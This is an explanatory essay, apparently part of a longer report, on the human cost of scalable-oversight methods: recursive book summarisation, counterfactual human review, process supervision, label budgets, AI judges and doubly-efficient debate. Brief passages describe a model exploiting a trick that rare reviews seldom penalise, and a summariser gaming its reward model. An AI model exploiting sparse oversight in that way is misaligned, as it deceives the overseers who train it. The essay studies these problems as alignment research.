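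This forecast rests on reasoning and rough guesses, and much depends on the handicap staying constant. If the same three steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 12 months and there would be no acceleration. The handicap could grow like this if data gets harder to judge the further it rises above human ability. Forethought replies that setting difficult problems and verifying the answers is easier than solving them. That is convincing for programs and proofs, but much less so for a transit plan, because no test can confirm that longer thought produced a better answer.

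Forethought is more cautious about the period before AI matches human researchers. It says data shortages already reduce the gains from training larger models on more text, and might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but much less material that shows good judgment about which research to pursue. If skills learned in one environment don't carry over well to others, developers may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job.

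A slowdown of this kind wouldn't necessarily help methods that rely on people. The remedies Forethought describes, such as longer thinking by AI systems, synthetic examples and algorithms that learn from less data, mostly reduce the human work needed to make models more capable. Iterated amplification would still need H's decisions to define what counts as a good answer. If computation keeps getting cheaper while an attorney still needs 15 minutes to handle a node, the human steps will make up a growing share of the cost, and developers will have more reason to leave them out.

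## Human time measured in a book-summary project

The working times in the attorney example were guesses, but researchers at OpenAI recorded how long people took in a real project. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, using about 100,000 labels from paid workers. No worker had to read a whole book to provide a training label. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), calls the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". The project is still the fullest published test of the approach with real people.

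The 2021 project is no longer a good guide to what models can do. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so it had to read a novel in pieces. Some newer models accept a million tokens, enough for most books in one prompt (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*). But they don't always use the text well. For a few famous books, including *Ulysses*, Fu and colleagues often got a more complete summary when the model worked from memory than when it had the full text. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries and found that the models dwelt more on the endings. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human-written ones above those of GPT-5.4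 and four other models 66% to 90% of the time, though only one of the five datasets was literary and stronger models have appeared since. The 2021 project is still worth studying for its record of human time and of what went wrong in training.

### A tree of summaries

A fixed program cuts each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens, breaking at chapter ends where it can. A model summarises each section in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into one text, and the same model summarises that. There are about 20 nodes at this second level, and usually two more levels before a single summary remains. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, which is short enough to need only three rounds:

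| Text | Pieces | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| The play | 1 | 25,433 |
| Summaries of sections | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

A section from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as will fit. It receives nothing from later in the book.

To collect a label, the system picks one node and has the best available models write all the summaries below it. A worker then reads the text at that node, which is either a passage of the book or a set of joined summaries. The worker either writes a summary (a demonstration) or picks the better of two model-written summaries (a comparison). The model learns to imitate the demonstrations.

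Comparisons train a reward model, following a procedure from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project on short Reddit posts. The reward model gives each summary y a score r(y). Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the workers' choices:

P(worker prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, the predicted chance that a worker prefers it is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the summarising model to maximise

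R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model now writes y, and π₀(y) is the probability that it would have done so after imitation alone. The second term makes it costly to drift far from human-like summaries, into text that the reward model has never seen and may score wrongly. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.02 in most runs. Even so, one of their models developed a strong preference for summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". They restarted each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation-trained model to keep such habits from building up.

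### What the project left out

In the book project, the program does all the splitting, so there is no human predictor H' that learns to split questions, and the labels teach the model only how to answer. The project also has no final distillation into a model that summarizes a whole book in one step, so every new book needs more than 200 calls. Wu and colleagues explain that a one-step model would have had to read far more text at once. They also expected it to save little computation, because most of the computation goes into the leaves, where a model has to read the whole book anyway.

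"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. The method is just as close to recursive reward modelling, since the lower summaries help a person judge the higher ones. The results show whether people can give a useful training signal when they have to rely on a model's account of material they haven't read. Because the decomposition was fixed, the project didn't test whether a model can learn to split questions as a person would.

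### Hours per label

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Read a whole book | over 12 hours |
| Write a summary of it | over 1 hour |
| Read the passage at a leaf | 2.5 minutes |
| Write a summary of the passage | 4 minutes |
| Choose between two summaries of it | 1.5 minutes |
| Do a task higher in the tree, including reading | 10 to 15 minutes |

Reading and summarising a book took more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues conclude that the hours spent on 100,000 labels would have produced at most 2,000 book summaries. Study guides couldn't have supplied the rest, because existing collections cover only a few hundred well-known titles.

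The true number of books is probably well under 2,000. At 13 hours each, 2,000 books would take 26,000 hours, or about 16 minutes for each of the 100,000 labels, and only tasks high in the tree took close to that long. If all the labels had come from leaves, half demonstrations and half comparisons, they would have taken about 6,900 hours, enough for roughly 530 books. The actual mix included slower tasks, so the number is between 530 and 2,000.

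### Writing summaries or comparing them

A single comparison at a leaf took 4 minutes including reading, compared with 6.5 minutes for a demonstration. Workers usually made three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage, so they read it only once. This should cut the time to 2.3 minutes per comparison, and in practice it was 1.8, less than a third of the time for a demonstration. But the three answers aren't fully independent. Three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, so the answers together carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information instead of 3.

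A demonstration may contain thousands of bits, so it could still have been the better purchase. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that training on comparisons gave better summaries than imitation did, but their model had imitated summaries by Reddit users, many of them poor. Wu and colleagues had the same trained workers produce both kinds of label, and tested them on leaf summaries with a model of 6 billion parameters. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the human time works out as follows:

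| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Human hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 1,083 | |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 692 | about as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 | none | 2,167 | |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,383 | clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

Replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons saved 36% of the human hours at both the smaller and the larger number of labels. The change left the quality of the summaries about the same with the smaller number and improved it with the larger. Demonstrations beyond the first 10,000 or so added little.

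This is probably because a model that can't yet summarize well needs examples of good summaries, which a comparison between two bad ones doesn't provide. Once the model writes passable summaries, a new demonstration mostly repeats what it already does. In a comparison, a person judges the model's own summaries, so the feedback is more likely to address mistakes it still makes. Imitation also doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, as Stiennon and colleagues point out.

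The same calculation might not favour either kind of human label today. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal amounts on preferences from people and from models. For summarisation, the models' preferences gave better results at every budget tested.

### Where the saving comes from

Splitting a book into pieces doesn't save human time by itself. If workers wrote every summary in one book's tree, the 200 leaves would take 6.5 minutes each, or nearly 22 hours, and the 20 nodes above them would add about 4 more. The total, roughly 26 hours, is twice as long as it would take to read the book and summarise it directly. Half of those hours would go into writing the 200 leaf summaries, which aren't wanted for their own sake. At this rate, 100,000 labels would cover about 450 complete trees.

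Leaving most nodes to the model saves human time. A worker can label the final summary of a novel in 10 to 15 minutes because the model has already written all the summaries below it. In the budget formula, this reduces n from about 220 nodes per finished example to 1. A longer book requires more computation but hardly any more human time, since the worker at the top still reads only a handful of summaries.

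Training on part of each book's tree works only if the model can also summarise passages that nobody has labelled. Wu and colleagues began with what they call the first subtree, which is the first node at the second level and the 10 to 13 leaves beneath it, or around 6% of a typical book's tree. A model trained only on first subtrees summarised whole books about as well as one trained on nodes from everywhere in the tree.

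This kind of generalisation is unusually easy in summarising, because the task at every node is to shorten a text. Training a model on the opening pages of one novel helps it summarise the final chapters of another. Transit planning involves many kinds of question, so people would probably have to label more kinds of node.

Checking the final summaries also required people to read whole books, which the tree was meant to avoid. Two workers read each of 40 test books and wrote their own summaries, which comes to more than 1,000 hours before they rated anything. Nobody could do this check for a task too large for people to do themselves.

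### How good the summaries were

The test books were the most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads. They weren't in GPT-3's training data, which mattered because the model readily used memorized information. When the researchers gave it a *Harry Potter* book with many of the names changed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

The two readers of each book rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries were far worse than the human ones on average, but over 5% of them scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone with the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, but the advantage was smaller with the 6-billion-parameter model.

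The workers complained most about summaries that assigned actions and relationships to the wrong characters. Many summaries read like lists of events and missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president. Non-fiction was easier, taking four of the top five places in the ratings even though it made up only six of the 40 books.

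### Why training on the whole tree didn't help

Summaries of full books scored well below the summaries at individual nodes. Wu and colleagues expected this, because mistakes at each level carry into the final text, as in the compounding formula for repeated distillation. They were less able to explain why labels from the full tree failed to beat labels from the first subtree. The last large model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

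Distribution shift is one possible cause. The model trains on summaries that an earlier model wrote, but in use it combines its own. Each round of training changes how it writes the lower summaries, which changes its inputs higher up. The problem gets worse towards the top of the tree and the end of the book. Wu and colleagues didn't measure it systematically, but they found that more training at the leaves usually improved the ratings one level up, which suggests that better inputs helped more than the shift hurt.

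Poor inputs also make the human labels less reliable. When the joined summaries at a node were incoherent, workers agreed less often about which new summary was better. Even on short Reddit posts, workers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A worker who can't tell what happened in a chapter has to guess which summary of it is better, and the reward model is then trained on that guess. Collecting labels high in the tree before the lower summaries are good enough can therefore waste the labels that take the most human time.

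The mix of nodes used in training may also have been wrong. About nine in ten nodes in a real tree are leaves, but leaves made up only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning. The best model trained this way did better than the first-subtree model at the higher nodes and worse at the lower ones, so the two were about equal overall. This doesn't explain the final model, which scored worse at every level. The researchers had tuned the large models very little because of the cost, and they couldn't rule out bad luck or a bug.

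### Asked for her hand

Some mistakes came from the decomposition itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model summarising the passage had only that text and some earlier summaries, and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

Workers at higher nodes had little chance of catching this because they were instructed to judge each summary only against its source text, not the book. Once the leaf summary mentioned marriage, a faithful summary of it would too, and a worker following the rules would mark that as accurate. In the published tree for *Romeo and Juliet*, a similar error reached the final summary, which has Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when in the play he buys it for himself.

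Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let workers and models consult the original text, with the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They didn't because GPT-3 couldn't read enough text at once and the workers' task would have become harder. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, later tried a similar approach with newer models on court documents and novels. They gave the model passages from the source whenever it merged summaries, and the resulting summaries scored higher on automatic measures of faithfulness.

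Access to the source helps only if someone knows what to look for. In a mystery, a detail from chapter 2 may matter only in chapter 30, after the model has left it out of its summary of chapter 2. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary to mention. Training couldn't correct this either, because Wu and colleagues rewarded each node separately, so a leaf summary received no extra reward for keeping a detail that the final summary would need.

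A small test suggests that asking for something more specific would help. For each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, the researchers ran the tree again, telling the model at every node to answer the question if it could and otherwise to summarise whatever was relevant to it. By their own count, the final texts correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This method takes more computation because each new question requires processing the whole book again.

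## Ways to train with fewer human labels

The book project used 100,000 labels for a task that any careful reader can judge. If each label had needed an attorney, at the $250 per accepted node worked out earlier, the labels would have cost $25 million. Developers can buy fewer expert judgments in several ways, but most of these replace a person's judgment with a prediction of it.

### Asking about a random sample

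A person supervising a machine usually either makes the decisions or watches and overrides the bad ones. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, republished on Arbital, describes an arrangement that takes less human time. Before each decision, the system flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If it comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. Otherwise, the system asks nobody. In both cases, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. It needs this prediction for every decision because it can't foresee the result of the flip.

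A system that makes a million decisions a day would need about ten reviews. At $250 each, the reviews would add a quarter of a cent to the cost of each decision. The system can also act within seconds while the reviewer takes hours, and a reviewer with more time should make fewer mistakes. The human predictor H', introduced in 2018, applies much the same idea to splitting questions.

Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the probability of consulting a human to zero. First, reviewers who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to do, though one person reviewing a few decisions a day for thousands of machines would stay in practice. Second, the system needs examples to learn from. A capable model might need very few, because it can draw on everything else it knows about people. For example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker wouldn't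 want them dropped.

A system that predicts well fails only when a prediction is wrong or when the human overseer would have made the same mistake, while one that predicts poorly makes mistakes that a person would have caught. Reviews this rare can't be relied on to catch bad decisions, since the system would make 100,000 of them, on average, before a person saw one. The reviews only supply training data, so the system has to predict a person's objection before anyone makes it.

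In another post on Arbital, Christiano argues that this kind of oversight could add a modest, fixed amount to the cost of training, however difficult the task. An overseer might spend several hours and ask AI assistants hundreds of questions about a decision the model made in a minute, but this happens during training and doesn't slow the finished system.

To keep such reviews rare, Christiano combines them with a cheap automatic reward, R, such as the money the model earned. The model receives R in every trial. In a random fraction ε of trials, the overseer also gives an approval score, A, and the model receives an additional

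(A − R) / ε

The average reward is then R + ε × (A − R) / ε = A, so the model trains on the overseer's approval even though most trials involve no overseer.

Suppose an automatic score gives a transit plan 7, the overseer would give it 5, and ε is 1%. The model receives 7 in 99 trials out of 100 and 7 − 2/0.01 = −193 in the other. The average is 5, as intended, but the rewards have a standard deviation of about 20, ten times the disagreement they are meant to correct. This noise slows learning, so ε can be very small only if the automatic score is already close to the overseer's.

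Christiano's refinement is to train another model to predict A. Its prediction, A′, serves as the reward in every trial, and the occasional correction becomes (A − A′) / ε. He suggests setting ε roughly equal to the predictor's typical error. If the predictor is usually off by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the overseer would judge 2% of trials, and the corrections would add noise of about 0.14. A run of a million trials would still need 20,000 judgments, or $5 million at the attorney's price, unless the predictor improved during the run.

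The claim that training needs a fixed amount of human feedback relies on Christiano's argument that this amount depends on how hard it is to learn what people approve of, which he takes to be unrelated to how hard the task is. This is plausible for a robot that has to avoid dropping boxes. But whether someone would approve of a transit plan after studying it depends on what the plan would do to the city, so a model that could predict that approval would already have learned much of transit planning.

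The method is also vulnerable to exploits. If a model finds a trick that earns R = 10 but deserves A = 0, and ε is 0.1%, it will use the trick about 1,000 times before receiving a penalty of 10,000. In theory, the penalty exactly cancels the gains. But training programs often limit how much one result can change a model, which would remove most of the penalty.

Christiano suspects that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or even twice as much. He still aims for zero overhead because he expects many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies to prove completely impractical.

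### Asking about convincing mistakes

Active learning selects the cases from which the model should learn most for people to label, whereas a random sample includes many cases the model already handles well. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used active learning to collect PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems.

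The labels are an example of process supervision. A labeller marks each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and training uses the labels up to the first mistake. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution one label, usually by checking its final answer. A reward model trained on step labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

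Process supervision resembles decomposition in dealing with work in small pieces, but the person does a different job. In iterated amplification, H decides what the pieces are, whereas in process supervision the model writes its own steps in one sequence and the person only grades them. The labeller has to follow the argument from the beginning, so checking a solution of 10,000 steps would be impractical. H's subquestions also help define what a good answer is, while the labels only record whether each step is sound, given a goal that someone has already fixed.

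Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model by having a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and selecting the one the reward model scored highest. The selected solutions were correct for 78% of 500 test problems. Later models solve nearly all such problems unaided, so the comparison between kinds of label now matters more than that score. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. An earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of supervision, but it used easier grade-school problems and much less human feedback.

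In mathematics, outcome labels take almost no human work because a program can compare answers with an answer key. Without an answer key, a person can only tell that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it. Labelling the steps up to the first mistake then takes about as much work as labelling the outcome, and it also records where the mistake is.

The researchers looked for convincing wrong answers for people to label, meaning solutions that the current reward model scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so labeling these solutions was likely to correct it. The researchers retrained the reward model several times during the project and used each new version to choose the next solutions.

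"Let's Verify Step by Step" measured the benefit of selecting which solutions to label over choosing them at random. Using human labellers would have been too expensive because the comparison needed several datasets, so the paper used its large reward model as the labeller and trained much smaller models, whose base models were pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A small selecting model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Four fifths of the chosen solutions were the most convincing wrong ones, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. Judging by how fast accuracy rose with the number of labels, this selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as random choice.

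If the estimate held for human labelers, it would be worth as much as a 62% cut in the price of a label, but it may not hold. With a model, labeling a subtle error costs the same as labeling an obvious one, but a person probably needs longer for the subtle error and is more likely to miss it. The advantage also seemed to shrink for the largest dataset, perhaps because taking 200 of the 1,000 solutions left little to choose from. When the researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had done in the human project, training became unstable and the results didn't improve, and they couldn't find out why.

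The greater obstacle for iterated amplification is that this kind of selection needs an answer key. A program can identify a wrong solution to an equation even when it is convincing, but it can't do the same for a bad transit plan. A developer could instead select cases where the model is unsure, which needs no answer key, but this would miss the model's confident mistakes.

### Mixing cheap labels with expensive ones

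Whether to buy a few careful labels or many careless ones depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how the best choice changes with the budget. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as questions about science or a short story, and set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. The correct labels came with the datasets, and a small language model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, supplied the weak ones. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

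| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With up to about $64, buying only weak labels worked best, because that budget buys too few correct labels to learn from. From $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. At $257, the best mix had nine weak labels for each correct one, so a little under half of the money went to weak labels. From about $1,000 upwards, Mallen and Belrose advise spending everything on correct labels. The best mix at $1,025 roughly fits this advice, since 30% of its labels were weak but they took only about 4% of the money.

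Weak labels help at first because they are right more often than not. After enough of them, the model has learned what it can from them, and a dollar improves it more when spent on correct labels, even though it buys only a tenth as many. In this middle range, it also helped to buy correct labels for the examples the partly trained model was least certain about. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it requires someone to label examples halfway through training.

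The mixture did best when the budget would buy about 250 to 500 expert labels, or roughly $64,000 to $128,000 at $250 for an attorney's node. These thresholds probably don't transfer directly to H's work, because the tests used only yes-or-no questions and the larger model already had much of the knowledge it needed. Stronger models need fewer examples to bring out their existing knowledge, which moves the range towards smaller budgets. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3's knowledge but weren't reliably enough for the 8-billion version.

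The price of the weak labels also excludes the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model before it produced any weak ones. At $1 each, those correct labels would have cost more than most of the budgets in the experiment. A developer without such labels would have to pay for them or use cheaper labelers.

Cheap labels are most dangerous when their errors are systematic. If junior planners tend to prefer the plan with the longer report, thousands of their labels will teach the model that preference, and the few hundred expert labels that follow may not cover enough good plans with short reports to correct it.

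When checked examples are scarce, it also matters which model trains on them. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend training the strongest available model on them, then distilling it into the smaller model that users will get. In their main experiment, they trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, then trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next word. The student solved 79.3% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 75.9% when it was trained directly on the checked problems instead. Distilling from the same teacher before it had been trained on those problems gave a worse result than either.

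A strong model can find good solutions by trial and error where a weak one mostly fails, so it learns more from each check. The same reasoning favours spending the human H's time on the amplified team and passing the benefit to the model X by distillation. But Xu and colleagues used automatic checks, so their results don't show how much training a given number of human judgments would support. A student trained this closely on one teacher may also pick up the teacher's hidden traits.

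### Letting a model do the judging

The most direct way to save on human labels is to generate labels automatically. For mathematics, a program can produce step labels from final answers. It takes a solution up to a given step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the final answer is right. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed when they continue from step five, but only 2 of 16 succeed from step six, step six probably contains a mistake. The method needs an answer key, and it can label a bad step as sound if a strong model recovers from the mistake. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that these labels generally led to worse reward models than human labels or a language model's judgment of each step. They kept only examples on which the two automatic methods agreed.

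When a task has no answer key, developers use AI feedback. A model compares two outputs, following written instructions about what to prefer, and its choices train the reward model in place of people's. This worked well in the summarisation tests by Banerjee and colleagues, but almost anyone can compare two summaries, whereas H in iterated amplification must make judgments for which experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour.

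*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could take over one such judgment. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to measure whether a defence will work against unfamiliar attacks. Each proposal got scores from four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. AI models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

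Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched that of colleagues only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68%, counting only judgments that the researcher called strongly confident. Sometimes researchers had disagreed simply because one of them misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

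The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. This is barely distinguishable from chance, because random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Every other model scored within that range. Fable 5 scored only 48% at its low-effort setting, and it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring each one separately.

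A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that the comparison favours people, because the researchers could talk to each other before giving their final scores while each model judged alone. One of the creators agreed that it would be more exact to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for anyone to form a considered opinion. These points weaken the claim that models have worse judgment than an individual expert. For a developer who wants to replace H, however, the careful judgments are the relevant standard, because H' should learn to predict them.

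Some of the models' errors came from paying too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

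Collecting more labels does little to correct errors that follow a pattern. A reward model trained on a million of Fable 5's choices would learn to reward proposals that stick closely to the question, and another million would strengthen that preference. More labels would help if the mistakes were random. About eight labels that are right 60% of the time would then carry as much information as one that is right 77% of the time, and eight model judgments cost far less than one from an expert. The researchers spent about 90 hours on the whole dataset, or roughly an hour for each pair that survived the filters.

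Research judgment is easier to test when experiments can show who was right. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and scores both by their results, not by anyone's preferences. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same AI coding agent and the same limits on time and computing, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. Each expert also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, compared with about ten minutes per proposal in *TASTE*.

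AI feedback is a more reasonable substitute for human labels when developers can check it against something other than human judgment. For example, a model can estimate the cost of building a tram line, and developers can compare its estimates with what cities paid for existing lines. But if the model has to choose between carrying more passengers and reaching two outlying districts, only people's considered judgments could show that it chose wrongly, so a developer would still have to collect enough of them to test it.

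### Debates that need a fixed number of judgments

A debate can reduce human work by its design, because the debaters search for the one point worth a person's attention. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved how far this can go in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They consider a question that some procedure of T steps can settle, where a step may be a simple calculation or a request for a human judgment. If the judgments are consistent, there is a debate with these properties:

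- A debater defending the correct answer can win with an amount of computation roughly proportional to T.
- The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is.
- Both hold even if the opponent has vastly more computing power.

The first two make the debate "doubly efficient". In Irving and colleagues' 2018 analysis of debate, an honest debater might have needed exponentially more computation than the procedure itself.

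In the simplest version, one debater carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step, predicting each human judgment instead of asking for it. The other debater names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, taking the earlier results as given. If the final answer is false, at least one step must fail to follow from the ones before it, so an able opponent can always name one. The opponent has no error to name if every step is right. For the 85-node tree used earlier, a person would judge one node for $250 instead of all of them for $21,250.

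The proof assumes that a suitable procedure exists, with steps that people can judge correctly one at a time. It assumes that the honest debater can carry out this procedure and predict people's judgments, much as H' does. It also assumes that the opponent is good enough to find a wrong step, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

People also don't always give the same judgment twice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this by assigning each judgment a probability and requiring the procedure to be stable, meaning that if every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a given final answer changes by at most K × δ. The number of judgments the debate needs then grows with K². If the answer depends on the average of 85 opinions, K is about 1 and the debate needs only a few judgments. If all 85 must come out a certain way, K can be as high as 85, which makes K² over 7,000. Asking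 people about every node would then take far fewer judgments than the debate.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to iterated amplification, because nobody in the amplified team is looking for the wrong node. If one node in an 85-node tree is wrong, checking one at random finds it 1.2% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 81 of the 85.

A developer could add an opponent, a model rewarded for naming a wrong node in the tree that H' and copies of X write out. H would judge only that node. This fits the theorem, but it turns amplification into a kind of debate and loses some of the savings from distillation. The theorem requires every step to be on record, while X normally answers a subquestion in one call with no tree beneath it. When the opponent disputes such an answer, X has to produce the missing steps. An X that learned the loop-of-eight shortcut may answer σ¹³(1)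 correctly but be unable to show how two applications of σ⁶ lead to that answer. It could then lose the debate despite being right, unless its training had also covered the steps.

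## Whether hard tasks can be broken into parts people can judge

Debate and iterated amplification both depend on the assumption that hard tasks can be broken into steps that a person can judge one at a time. The weak version of this assumption is that H can split a question in some way that lets the team, Amplify^H(X), answer it at least slightly better than X does alone. The strong version is that repeated splitting can reach any answer that one person could reach by thinking for a very long time, even if each participant works only briefly on a self-contained question. A question is self-contained if someone can answer it without knowing about the larger task.

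A single round of training needs only the weak version, as long as distillation loses less than the split gains. Many rounds need more than the weak version, because H has to keep finding useful splits as X improves. If the first round made X 10% better, the next 5%, the one after that 2.5% and so on, X would never get more than about 21% better than at the start.

The larger hopes for the method depend on the strong version. Without it, HCH isn't a good stand-in for what a person would conclude after long thought, and amplification can't compete with other training methods on every task they can learn. As Nguyen explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, optimism about HCH starts from the intuition that some people are above a "universality threshold", meaning that with enough time they could solve any relevant task. The strong version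 adds the claim that their long thought can be cut into short pieces.

Amplification could also do harm if it works only on tasks that can be broken into parts. Nguyen reports Wei Dai's worry that it might favour the wrong abilities. If designing more destructive weapons is easy to break into parts and helping countries cooperate isn't, amplification would help people with the weapons but not the cooperation.

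Training for approval is less demanding because the team only has to break the task of judging X's answer into parts, not the task of producing one. Researchers have tested both kinds of decomposition with people.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The research organisation Ought (2018) studied whether hard tasks can be broken into parts people can judge, which it called "factored cognition". It built an app called Mosaic for answering questions arranged in a tree, and a simpler one, Relay, to find out what strategies people come up with when they don't have to follow the question-and-answer format.

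In Relay, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which need both mathematical insight and working code. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Between September and November 2018 the players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

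One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so people working alone would probably have solved far more than the four that the teams solved in the same time. But the time was spread unevenly across problems, and 15 of the 40 had chains of five people or fewer. Ought hadn't made a rigorous comparison, and concluded only that relay work is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. It didn't continue the project.

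In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading the notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to amplification predicts this sort of trouble. He doubts that short-lived workers who pass notes to each other can hold the understanding needed to solve a hard problem. A note can state a theorem in one line, but a reader who doesn't know the field may need weeks to learn what the line means. If each worker has only a day, or ten minutes, none of them can learn enough to use the theorem.

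One reply is that Relay used the wrong structure. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* distinguishes iteration from recursion. With three workers, iteration on a problem x is

f(x) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Each worker receives the problem, the number of turns left and the previous worker's notes. Together the workers can do a lot of thinking, but only if each has time to read the notes and write new ones. In recursion, a worker hands parts of the problem to others, who can do the same, and nobody has to take in all the earlier work. Amplification is recursive, so the person who writes the prime test doesn't need to know about the puzzle. Finding the 41-player bug would still have been hard, because whoever looks for it has to know both what the program should do and what it does.

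Relay players started from nothing each time, whereas a copy of X keeps what it learned in earlier rounds of training. If X has learned calculus, H can ask it a calculus question without including a textbook. This answers much of the objection for knowledge X already has, but less of it for new ideas, because short pieces of work must add up to a new idea before X can learn it.

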